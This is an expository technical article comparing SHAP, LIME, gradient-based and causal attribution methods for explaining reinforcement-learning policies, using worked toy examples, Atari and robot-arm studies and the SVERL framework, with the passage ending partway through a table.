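# Comparing SHAP and other attribution methods on reinforcement-learning policies

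## Policies, feature attributions and the two standards they are judged by

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns from rewards which actions to take in its environment. The rule it learns for choosing actions is its policy. Today the policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell by reading its weights why the agent braked or turned left. Feature attribution methods are one response to this problem. They score how much each input contributed to a given output of the network. SHAP, LIME, integrated gradients and saliency maps are among the best-known methods. Researchers developed them mainly for classifiers and similar predictors, and later applied them to agents.

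Different methods often give different scores for the same decision, so anyone who uses them needs a way to tell good scores from bad ones. Researchers apply two standards, faithfulness and understandability. Faithfulness is how well the scores reflect what drives the network's output, and understandability is how well they help a person make sense of the agent. A method can do well by one standard and badly by the other.

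### States, actions and returns

In *Lunar Lander*, an environment in the open-source library Gymnasium, an agent must land a simulated spacecraft on a pad. At each time step, the agent observes a state consisting of eight numbers, called state features: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical speed, angle, angular velocity, and two on-off readings for whether each leg touches the ground. It then takes one of four actions: fire the main engine, fire the left steering engine, fire the right steering engine, or do nothing.

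The environment returns a reward after every step. The reward goes up as the lander gets closer to the pad and slows down, and goes down as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points. Each frame of main-engine fire subtracts 0.3 points, and each frame of side-engine fire subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An episode that scores at least 200 points counts as a solution.

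A policy, written $\pi$, maps each state $s$ to an action, or to a probability $\pi(s,a)$ for every action $a$. The agent tries to maximise its return, the total of the rewards still to come:

$$G_t=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+k+1}$ is a future reward, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a landing bonus of 100 points counts for about 37 points if it is delayed by 100 steps.

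The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in $s$ and then follows $\pi$. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus a reference value for the same state, such as the average Q-value over all four actions. Agents rarely have the exact values, so they learn value estimates instead. Some agents have no separate policy network and take the action with the highest estimated Q-value.

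### Attributions and the Shapley value

Suppose the lander is falling fast and the policy gives the main engine a probability of 0.9, but would give it 0.3 without any of the eight readings. An attribution splits the difference of 0.6 among the features. Vertical speed might get +0.45, height +0.20, angle −0.05 and the other five readings zero. The negative score means the angle made the policy slightly less likely to fire the main engine.

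These numbers are a local attribution, because they concern one state. A global attribution averages local ones over many states to describe the policy in general, but opposite effects can cancel to nearly zero in the average. For example, vertical speed may push the policy towards the main engine during a fast fall and away from it during a gentle descent. Practitioners therefore often average the absolute values of the scores, which keeps the feature visible but loses the direction of its effect.

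How should anyone divide the 0.6? The most influential answer comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley asked in 1953 how to divide a joint payoff fairly among the players who produced it. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, apply his answer to agents. A game consists of a set of players $F$ and a characteristic function $v$, which assigns a payoff $v(C)$ to every group $C$ of players. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

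$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the marginal contribution of $i$, which is the increase in payoff when $i$ joins the group $C$. The fraction is the share of all joining orders in which exactly the members of $C$ join before $i$. The sum is therefore the average marginal contribution of $i$ over all joining orders.

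Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members. Parties A and B hold 49 seats each, party C holds 2, and a vote needs a simple majority, so $v$ is 1 for a group that can pass a vote and 0 for a group that cannot. No party can pass a vote alone, but any two can, since even a large party and C together have 51 seats. The second party to join therefore always turns a failed vote into a passed one. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of one third, even though C holds only 2% of the seats. If two seats move from B to A, A has 51 and can pass any vote alone, so its Shapley value rises to 1 and the other two fall to 0.

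The same gap separates the size of a reading from its attribution. A lander's height may be a large number and its angle a small one, and that alone settles nothing about which of them moved the policy. (The raw sizes are hard to compare anyway: Gymnasium warns that the units are inconsistent, with angular velocity in steps of 0.4 radians per second.)

Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms:

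- **Efficiency.** The players' shares add up to the payoff of the full group minus the payoff of the empty group.
- **Linearity.** If a game is a weighted sum of two games, each player's share is the same weighted sum of its shares in the two.
- **Symmetry.** Two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Nullity.** A player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.

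Beechey and colleagues mistakenly describe nullity as a consequence of the other three axioms. Splitting the payoff equally among all players satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, yet gives a share to a player who contributes nothing. In the 51-47-2 parliament, an equal split would give each party a third, and only nullity rules that out. Linearity matters for global attributions because it ensures that the average of a feature's Shapley values over many states is itself the Shapley value of an averaged game. This is not guaranteed for an average of their absolute values.

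When explaining a policy, the analyst treats the features as the players, and $v(C)$ is, for example, the probability that the policy fires the main engine given only the readings in $C$. Beechey and colleagues illustrate a difficulty with this step using a self-driving car at a junction. A road sign shows a direction and a distance, and the car turns right. Agent A follows the direction and ignores the distance. Agent B would turn right if it saw either one. Each agent picks a side at random when it sees neither. The two agents behave identically when they see the whole sign, but the Shapley values for turning right are 0.5 for direction and 0 for distance in agent A, and 0.25 for each in agent B. The difference comes entirely from what the agents would do with part of the sign missing. A trained network normally receives all its inputs at once, so the analyst has to supply a rule for missing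 ones.

Other methods need comparable choices, such as a reference input or a neighbourhood of similar inputs. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write, "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." The axioms guarantee a fair division of the payoff in the game the analyst has set up, but whether that game matches how the network works has to be tested separately.

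### Faithfulness and understanding

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language-processing models, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility, a distinction that later work still relies on. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2022) call faithfulness "fidelity", meaning that the pixels a map marks as most relevant should be the ones most relevant to the agent's strategy.

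Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the network must lose some information, so a determined critic can always find an input where the two differ. The degree of faithfulness is also hard to measure, because no one can observe a network's reasoning directly and compare it with a list of scores. Researchers instead use indirect tests, such as altering the highest-scoring features and checking whether the output changes. These tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, still treats validating faithfulness as an open problem.

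Understandability covers several things that studies often treat as one. Plausibility is how reasonable an explanation looks. Satisfaction is whether people like it and feel it helped. Trust is how willing they are to rely on the agent afterwards, which is good only if the agent deserves it. Researchers usually measure these three with questionnaires, whereas tests of whether people can predict or correct the agent have right and wrong answers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, propose asking people which action the agent will take next, which of several goals it pursues, or what change to the scene would make it act differently. They also suggest scoring how well a person and an agent work as a team. They admit that some of these tests are crude, because a participant can guess the next action and predicting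 one move reveals little about an episode of a thousand.

Users' satisfaction with an explanation is a poor substitute for these tests. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, asked 189 people to choose the best ages at which to claim a US state pension. A third practised without explanations, a third with useful ones, and a third with empty ones that only restated known facts. In a later test, the average error was 2.5 years after useful explanations, 3.1 after empty ones and 2.9 after none. Yet the empty explanations left people as satisfied with the software agent as the useful ones did. This evidence is limited, because the explanations were sentences that the researchers wrote about a pension calculator. The difference in error between useful explanations and none was also not statistically significant, although the useful group did earn significantly higher bonuses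 for accuracy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) also measured satisfaction separately from whether people could name the cause of an agent's problem. In one scenario, 86% of people with explanations found the cause, against 33% of those without.

Prediction tests do not fit neatly under either standard. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) gives a language model a written explanation of a game-playing policy, asks it to predict the policy's decision in a state it has not seen, and treats its accuracy as a measure of faithfulness. This is partly reasonable, because an explanation that misdescribes the policy should lead to bad predictions. But a reader can also predict badly because a faithful explanation is hard to read, or predict well by knowing the game.

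Jacovi and Goldberg invented a case to show that an explanation can be useful without being at all faithful to the model. In their example, a heat map highlights random content words whenever a text model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People soon learn to rely on the model when the map looks sensible, and they make better decisions even though the map doesn't show which words the model used.

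People can't check an attribution map against what the network relied on, because they don't know what that was. They compare it with how they would do the task themselves. A lander attribution that ranks vertical speed first looks right to anyone who knows that a fast fall is dangerous. It would look just as right if the network ignored speed and used height, provided that the two rise and fall together on its usual descents.

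In Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall, trained agents are widely said to learn to dig a tunnel through the wall and aim the ball through it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, show a saliency map that highlights the tunnel and seems to confirm this. When they mirrored the wall, so that the tunnel lay on the other side, the highlight did not follow it, whether or not they also mirrored the ball and paddle. They also reviewed 11 papers that had used saliency maps to explain agents and found 46 claims about behaviour, of which 3 came with any further experimental evidence.

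A map can fail in a more basic way, by depending too little on the agent's learned weights. Huber and colleagues tested for this by replacing the weights of Atari agents with random ones, starting at the output layer, and checking how much each method's maps changed. One popular method for agents, which blurs small patches of the screen, produced maps that depended little on the output layer, which turns the network's internal signals into a Q-value for each action. Such a map can look sensible and still carry little information about why the agent preferred one action to another.

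### How a policy differs from a classifier

An image classifier labels each picture separately, whereas a policy acts repeatedly, and an action may serve a goal far in the future. The lander, for example, may fire its engine now to prepare for a touchdown a hundred steps away. Huber and colleagues point out that a delayed reward that shapes a decision may leave no trace in the current state. An attribution can only distribute credit among the features in that state. Research has been slow to adapt. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) counts 176 works that explain whole policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences of behaviour. He suspects that this reflects the influence of methods made for classifiers, which explain either one decision or the whole model.

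A policy's actions also determine which states it meets next. If a faulty height sensor makes the lander fire too late, every later reading changes as well, and the harm may show up only at the crash. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) studied this loop in a robot policy that takes camera images, readings of the robot's own position and a written instruction. They replaced one kind of input during one phase of a task, ran the whole task again, and recorded whether the robot still succeeded. Across 30 tasks, this identified the information needed for success more faithfully than measuring the immediate change in the robot's action. In 25 of the tasks, the most important kind of input changed between phases, which a single average over the episode would have hidden. The robot policy learned from demonstrations, not reward, but the loop is the same. The loop also complicates global attributions,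 because two landers that fly differently visit different states, and their average attributions may differ even where both policies would treat the same state alike.

Finally, there is no label for which feature should have mattered to the agent. Ordinary photographs have no such label either, but researchers can create one for a classifier by adding an artificial mark to the training images and making the correct answer depend on it. They then check whether an attribution highlights the mark. Huber and colleagues see no obvious way to do this with an agent, because it has no ready-made dataset to modify and a planted feature might affect its long-term plans in ways that nobody can specify beforehand.

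Without a label, faithfulness tests can fail to distinguish between attribution methods. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared three methods on neural policies that plan delivery routes. Altering the stop that a method scored highest changed the policy's decision in about half of all steps, and this rate varied by less than two percentage points across the methods. The methods still differed on which kind of input mattered most.

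## How SHAP and its rivals compute their scores

Most attribution methods run the policy on altered copies of a state and compare the outputs, while others use the network's gradients. Even with two features, the scores depend on how the analyst alters the state and combines the results.

Suppose a car has two obstacle sensors, and its policy brakes with probability 0.9 if at least one is on and 0.1 if both are off. Both are now on. The simplest test switches off one sensor at a time. Because the other sensor stays on, the braking probability stays at 0.9 and each sensor scores 0, even though the two together raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9.

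Shapley values also count what a sensor adds when the other is missing. With both sensors off as the baseline, the characteristic function $v$ is 0.1 when neither reading is known and 0.9 when one or both are. Whichever sensor joins first adds 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4.

Both pairs of scores are correct. The zeros mean that the car would still brake if either sensor failed. This does not imply that the policy ignores its sensors. The Shapley values divide the credit for braking between the two sensors.

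### KernelSHAP

A state with $n$ features has $2^n$ possible groups of known features, or coalitions. Lunar Lander's eight readings give 256 coalitions, but the 27 readings of Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, give about 134 million. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, short for Shapley additive explanations, as a family of ways to approximate the full calculation. KernelSHAP, the most general of them, needs only the policy's inputs and outputs. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to agents in six simulated control tasks. The procedure has five steps:

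1. Choose a state $s$ and one output of the policy, $f(s)$, such as the thrust of the main engine.
2. Record states while the agent acts. These are the background data. Engelhardt and colleagues recorded ten episodes and condensed them by clustering, since a small set turned out to be enough.
3. Draw a coalition at random and write it as a list $z$ of ones and zeros, with 1 for a known feature and 0 for an unknown one.
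4. Keep the known features at their values in $s$, replace the unknown ones with values from the background data, and run the policy. The average output over the background states is $v(z)$.
5. Repeat for many coalitions, then fit a linear model $g(z)=\phi_0+\sum_i\phi_i z_i$ to the results. Its coefficients $\phi_i$ are the SHAP values.

The fit minimises a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\sum_z w(z)\,\bigl[v(z)-g(z)\bigr]^2,\qquad w(z)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

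Here $|z|$ is the number of known features. The weighting rule $w$, called the Shapley kernel, gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions. With eight features, a coalition of one or seven gets a weight of 0.125, which is 20 times the 0.00625 given to a coalition of four. Coalitions of one and seven show the effect of knowing only one feature or missing only one.

The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, so the linear model must match the policy exactly on both. The scores therefore add up to the difference between $f(s)$ and the average output on the background data. Lundberg and Lee proved that fitting the linear model to all coalitions with these weights gives the exact Shapley values. In the car example, the two exact matches fix $\phi_0$ at 0.1 and the sum of the scores at 0.8. Each single-sensor coalition pulls its sensor's score towards 0.8, and the best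 fit gives each sensor 0.4.

A SHAP value measures how far a reading moved one output away from its average. An agent with several continuous actions needs a separate set of values for each action. In Ant, the policy sets eight joint torques from 27 readings, so a single state produces 216 scores.

### Scores from a network's gradients

An analyst with access to the network's weights can use gradients, which are faster to compute. The gradient $\partial f/\partial s_i$ measures how quickly the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. The simplest saliency maps show the size of this gradient at every pixel. These maps only reflect the effect of tiny changes, so a policy that is already certain to brake may have gradients near zero everywhere.

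Integrated gradients covers larger changes. It adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline state $b$ to the actual state $s$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i=(s_i-b_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(b+\alpha(s-b)\bigr)}{\partial s_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(s)-f(b)$, so each one measures how much its feature contributed to the change from the baseline. In practice, a sum over a few dozen points replaces the integral. *AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) used 50 points in a benchmark of classifiers.

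The choice of baseline can reverse the result. Sarpong and Commey consider a model whose output is the product of two readings, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), each reading scores ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first scores 0 and the second scores 1, because only the second differs from the baseline. A policy may have no natural baseline. In Lunar Lander, for example, an all-zero state puts the craft at rest on the pad with neither leg touching the ground.

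GradientSHAP avoids relying on one baseline by averaging over many. It repeatedly draws a background state $s'$ and a random point on the line from $s'$ to $s$:

$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{s',\,\alpha}\!\left[(s_i-s'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(s'+\alpha(s-s')\bigr)}{\partial s_i}\right]$$

Each score then measures how much a feature contributed to the difference from a typical state. Despite the method's name, the scores need not equal the Shapley values. If the output is $x_1^2x_2$, both features equal 1 and the only baseline is zero, the formula gives ⅔ for $x_1$ and ⅓ for $x_2$. The Shapley values are ½ and ½, because the output stays at zero unless both features change from the baseline.

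DeepSHAP addresses the same question with a different calculation. It builds on DeepLIFT, a method that compares the activity of each unit in the network with its activity on a reference input. For each unit, DeepSHAP divides the change in output by the change in input to get a multiplier. It then combines the multipliers backwards through the layers, until every feature has a multiplier $m_i$ for the final output. With a single reference $b$, the score is

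$$\phi_i\approx m_i\,(s_i-b_i)$$

and with background data the analyst averages over several references. Sarpong and Commey describe DeepSHAP as exact for networks built from linear layers and ReLUs, units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, when the baseline is fixed. A single ReLU is enough to disprove this. Let the output be $\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2)$, with both readings at 1 and a baseline of zero. DeepSHAP gives 2 and −1. The Shapley values are 1.5 and −0.5, because $x_2$ has nothing to subtract from when it joins first.

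### TreeSHAP on an imitation of the policy

TreeSHAP can compute Shapley values for models made of decision trees without evaluating every coalition. Its running time is proportional to $TLD^2$, where $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves and $D$ the depth.

Policies are rarely trees, so in *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) train a tree model to imitate the policy. They record the states an agent visits and the actions it takes, then fit LightGBM, a model that adds up the outputs of many small trees, to predict the actions from the states. They run TreeSHAP on this surrogate policy and call the whole procedure TabularSHAP.

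The scores show which features affected the surrogate's output. They describe the original policy only if the surrogate relies on the same features, which is not guaranteed even when the surrogate matches the policy's actions. For example, if two sensors always give the same reading, a surrogate tree can reproduce every action while using the sensor that the policy ignores.

### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model $g$ to the policy's behaviour near one state:

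$$\arg\min_{g}\;L(f,g,\pi_s)+\Omega(g)$$

The loss $L$ measures how badly $g$ reproduces the policy's output on altered copies of the state. The kernel $\pi_s$ (not a policy here) gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and $\Omega$ penalises complicated models. For an agent that plays Atari games, Huber and colleagues divide the screen into regions of similar colour, black out random combinations of them, and fit a linear model that predicts the agent's output from which regions remain. The scores are the weights of that model, and they indicate which regions a simple rule would use to mimic the agent on altered copies of this screen.

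KernelSHAP is a version of LIME with the Shapley kernel and no penalty. LIME's usual kernel shrinks exponentially with distance, and *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the two kernels divide nonlinear effects among features quite differently. The car with two interchangeable sensors shows how. Suppose each switched-off sensor divides a copy's weight by $r$. An unpenalised linear fit to all four combinations gives each sensor a score of

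$$\frac{0.8}{1+r}$$

With equal weights ($r=1$), this is the Shapley value of 0.4. With $r=3$ it falls to 0.2, and as $r$ grows it approaches 0, the result of hiding one sensor at a time. Changing the kernel width therefore changes what the scores measure. The scores also stop summing to the full 0.8 rise in braking probability, and at $r=3$ they account for only 0.4 of it.

### Maps for agents that see images

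Four other methods alter parts of an image. Huber and colleagues formulate all four for an agent that estimates a Q-value $q(I,a)$ for each action $a$ from a screen $I$. Below, $I'$ is an altered screen and $S(\lambda)$ is the score of pixel $\lambda$.

**Occlusion** slides a plain square across the screen and records the Q-value of the chosen action each time:

$$S(\lambda)=1-q(I',a)$$

After rescaling, this gives the same map as the drop $q(I,a)-q(I',a)$, which is how much the chosen action's estimated value falls when one patch is covered. Like the first test of the car, occlusion can miss information that appears in two places.

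**Noise sensitivity** uses a blur. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, designed it because a plain square adds edges and colours of its own, whereas a blur merely makes the position of a ball less certain. They mix the screen with a blurred copy $A$, using a mask $M$ that is strongest at the pixel of interest and fades around it, and measure how far all the outputs move:

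$$I'=I\odot(1-M)+A\odot M,\qquad S(\lambda)=\tfrac12\,\lVert u(I)-u(I')\rVert^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The vector $u(I)$ holds the policy's raw outputs before their conversion to probabilities, or all the Q-values if the agent has no separate policy network. The score measures how much the outputs as a whole change when a region becomes unclear, but it can't show which action the region favoured.

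**RISE** (randomized input sampling for explanation) hides many regions at once. It draws $N$ random masks $M_k$, keeping each cell of a coarse grid with probability $p$, and averages the Q-values of the masked screens in which a pixel stays visible:

$$S(\lambda)=\frac{1}{pN}\sum_{k=1}^{N}q(I\odot M_k,a)\,M_k(\lambda)$$

RISE scores a pixel by the average Q-value when that pixel is visible. It detects the redundant sensors that occlusion misses. For the car's braking probability with $p=½$, it gives each of these sensors a score of 0.9. It would also give an irrelevant third sensor 0.7, so only the differences between scores are informative.

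**SARFA** (specific and relevant feature attribution), from *Explain Your Move* (2019), looks for regions that matter to one action in particular. It turns the Q-values into a softmax probability $P$ and measures how much the chosen action loses:

$$\Delta p=P(I,a)-P(I',a),\qquad P(I,a)=\frac{e^{q(I,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{q(I,a')}}$$

It then checks whether the alteration also changed the agent's preferences among the remaining actions:

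$$K=\frac{1}{1+D_{\mathrm{KL}}},\qquad S(\lambda)=\frac{2K\,\Delta p}{K+\Delta p}$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here it compares the probabilities of the remaining actions before and after the alteration, so $K$ is 1 if their proportions stay the same. The final score is high only if both $\Delta p$ and $K$ are high.

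If altering a region raises all four of an agent's Q-values by 1, the softmax probabilities don't change, so SARFA gives the region a score of 0. Noise sensitivity gives it a score of ½ × 4 = 2.

### Off-manifold and on-manifold filling-in

KernelSHAP fills in unknown features without regard to the known ones. This departs from SHAP's own definition, in which Lundberg and Lee average the output only over states that match the known features. They presented KernelSHAP's method as an approximation that assumes independent features. Writing $s_C$ for the known features and $\bar C$ for the unknown ones, the two rules are

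$$v_{\text{off}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(s_C,S_{\bar C})\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{on}}(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(S)\mid S_C=s_C\bigr]$$

The first is called off-manifold and the second on-manifold, where the manifold is the set of states that actually occur. Many papers use the terms "marginal" and "conditional" instead.

In a second example, the car's policy reads only sensor 1, and brakes with probability 0.9 if that sensor is on and 0.1 if it is off. Sensor 2 always copies sensor 1. Both are on in half of the states that the car visits, including the current one. The average braking probability is 0.5 when neither reading is known, and 0.9 when sensor 1 is known to be on.

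The rules give different results when only sensor 2 is known. The off-manifold rule draws sensor 1's value from all visited states, half of which have it on, and gives 0.5. The on-manifold rule uses only states in which sensor 2 is on. Sensor 1 is on in all of them, so the result is 0.9. The last two rows of the table use the causal rule explained below.

| Rule for unknown features | $v$ with only sensor 1 known | $v$ with only sensor 2 known | Score of sensor 1 | Score of sensor 2 |
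|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-manifold | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| On-manifold | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Causal, sensor 2 copies sensor 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Causal, sensor 1 copies sensor 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

On-manifold filling-in gives half the credit to a sensor that the policy never reads. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use nearly the same example to argue that the on-manifold rule is wrong in principle. A policy is a program whose inputs cause its output. They say an analyst should find the effect of one input by setting it by hand and letting the others vary as they normally do, regardless of the value just set. The nullity axiom doesn't rule out credit for the unread sensor, because it applies to the game and not to the policy, and sensor 2 contributes to the on-manifold game by revealing the value of sensor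 1.

The off-manifold rule is also easier to apply because it needs only recorded states. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026), recent releases of TreeSHAP use it by default.

The off-manifold method runs the policy on states that never occur, such as a car with one sensor on and its copy off, where training never taught the network what to do. A second network could behave identically in every visited state, but never brake when only sensor 1 is on and always brake when only sensor 2 is on. Its off-manifold scores would be −0.05 and 0.45 instead of 0.4 and 0, while its on-manifold scores would still be 0.2 and 0.2. *shapr* (2025), which presents software for on-manifold values, warns that off-manifold ones can mislead when features depend strongly on each other.

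A supporter of off-manifold values could reply that −0.05 and 0.45 correctly describe the second network, and that the difference would matter if a sensor broke. On-manifold values can't show an engineer which sensor the car depends on, because a policy that read only sensor 2 would get the same 0.2 and 0.2.

Beechey and colleagues nevertheless make the on-manifold rule their main choice for agents. They define the probability of action $a$ given the features in $C$ as

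$$v(C)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

where $p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)$ is the probability that an agent following $\pi$ is in state $s'$, given the known features. They prove that, of all rules that see only those features, this one has the smallest mean squared difference from the original action probabilities. They considered training a new agent on the reduced inputs, but it would be solving a different problem and might behave nothing like the original. They also considered marking missing features with a special value, but an ordinary network has no reason to treat such a value as "unknown".

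The hard part is estimating $p^{\pi}$ for every coalition. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (Beechey and Şimşek, 2025) avoids this by training a second network to predict the original policy's action probabilities from visited states in which random features have been overwritten with an impossible value. Several states can look identical after this masking, so the network learns the average of their action probabilities, which is $v(C)$. The impossible value works here because the second network has learned that it marks a missing feature. A third network then learns to output the Shapley values directly. Beechey and Şimşek prove that both added networks would be exact if they were flexible enough and perfectly trained, conditions that real networks only approach.

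Researchers have not settled on one rule for filling in unknown features. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls the on-manifold version standard, although TreeSHAP does not use it by default. *ReShap* (2026) uses the on-manifold version to explain policies, while *SHAP-Guided Kernel Actor-Critic for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers both rules for explaining an agent's value estimate. Off-manifold scores may be easier to read. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), the variant that analysts rated clearest draws every unknown feature separately, which creates even more impossible combinations.

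### Causal Shapley values

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, propose a third rule. They ask what the output would be if someone set the known features in the real world:

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(S)\mid do(S_C=s_C)\bigr]$$

The *do* notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an intervention rather than an observation. Setting a feature also changes its effects but not its causes. In the car, forcing sensor 2 on has no effect on sensor 1, so the scores are 0.4 and 0. If sensor 1 copied sensor 2 instead, forcing sensor 2 on would also switch sensor 1 on. Both scores would then be 0.2, because sensor 2 would influence the brakes through sensor 1. On-manifold values are the same in both cases.

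Heskes and colleagues can also split each score into a direct effect and an indirect effect that passes through other features. Off-manifold values contain only direct effects. In their example, a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature and ignores the season. The off-manifold explanations are identical for two days at 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter, even though 13°C is cool for autumn and warm for winter. Heskes and colleagues argue that people explain events by comparing them with what is normal, so a useful explanation should mention the season.

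Janzing and colleagues also appeal to interventions, but on the program's inputs rather than on the world. This is why "interventional" in SHAP software usually means off-manifold. Causal values require a causal diagram, and errors in the diagram lead to errors in the scores. Causal values also describe the policy and its environment together, which is a drawback for anyone studying only the network.

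### A comparison on a robot arm

Remman, Strümke and Lekkas (2021), in *Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation*, compared causal SHAP with KernelSHAP on a real robot arm. The arm had to move a lever from a random starting angle to a random target angle. The policy had eight input features: three joint angles, the gripper's opening, the horizontal and vertical distances from the gripper to the lever, and the lever's current and target angles. It had four outputs, one for each of three joints and one to open or close the gripper. The agent trained in two simulators before controlling the real arm.

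The researchers recorded 15 episodes on the real arm and picked three moments to explain: pushing the lever, grasping it and pulling it. They used the remaining episodes as background data. For causal SHAP, they also had to specify which features influence which. They put the target angle first in the causal order, then the joint angles, then the gripper opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's current angle.

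During the push, causal SHAP and KernelSHAP both gave the gripper opening the lowest scores for the three joint movements. But overall, causal SHAP gave more credit to the joint angles and KernelSHAP gave more to the two distances. During the pull, the distances made up over half of KernelSHAP's total for three of the four outputs. The joint angles and the distances carry much of the same information, because the joint angles determine where the gripper is.

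Remman and colleagues conclude that causal knowledge can make explanations agree better with human intuition, and they note that the policy directly controls the joint angles. Their argument is about plausibility; they compared plots by eye for three moments from one agent, and did not test whether either set of scores was faithful or ask users what they thought. Causal SHAP moves credit towards features early in the ordering, and the researchers had placed the joint angles before the distances, so the shift is not evidence that the network relied on the joint angles.

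Oddly, causal SHAP also gave the lever's current angle the lowest overall score at the moment of grasping, although the arm can hardly grasp the lever without information about its position. The researchers suspect that the method shifted some of that feature's credit to features above it in the ordering. Their software also required a complete ordering, so they had to list the target angle as a possible cause of everything else and the joint angles as causes of the gripper opening. The target angle's scores were about the same under both methods, so listing it as a possible cause of everything else probably did little harm.

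## What is being explained: the action, the value estimate or the return

In the robot-arm comparison, causal SHAP and KernelSHAP filled in unknown features differently, but both explained the arm's next movement. Neither could show whether a reading helped the arm turn the lever. A reading can determine an agent's action without affecting its return if another action would have worked just as well.

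*Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) builds a framework around this distinction, called SVERL (Shapley values for explaining reinforcement learning). It has three targets, which Beechey and colleagues named behaviour, prediction and outcome when they extended the framework in 2025. Behaviour is what the agent does in a state, prediction is an estimate of the return from that state, and outcome is the return the agent actually collects.

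### Three characteristic functions

The three targets differ only in the characteristic function $v(C)$.

For behaviour, $v_{\text{beh}}(C)$ is the on-manifold average from the previous section: the probability of action $a$, averaged over the visited states that share the known features. For a continuous action such as a torque, the mean action replaces the probability. Prediction takes the same kind of average over a value estimate $\hat V$:

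$$v_{\text{pred}}(C)=\sum_{s'}p^{\pi}(s'\mid s_C)\,\hat V(s')$$

The estimate can come from the agent or from an observer, and it need not be accurate.

Outcome requires a changed policy $\mu$. Whenever the agent is in the state $s$ under study, it chooses actions with the probabilities $v_{\text{beh}}(C)$, as if it knew only the features in $C$. Everywhere else it sees the full state and follows its original policy $\pi$. The characteristic function is the expected return under $\mu$:

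$$v_{\text{out}}(C)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\bigl[G_t\mid S_t=s\bigr]$$

A feature receives outcome credit only if knowing it changes the agent's actions and that change affects the return. The prediction function, by contrast, leaves the agent's actions unchanged.

The self-driving car that reads road signs shows how much the action, the value estimate and the return can differ. At the first of two junctions, the sign points right and says 10 miles. The car turns right, although a left turn would lead to an equally short route. At the second, the sign points left and says 2 miles. The car turns left and arrives, whereas a right turn would take it off the map and end the episode. Each turn costs 1 point and arrival earns 10, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second.

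| Junction | Behaviour (probability of the turn taken) | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: sign points right, 10 miles | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Second: sign points left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +0.25 | +2.5 |

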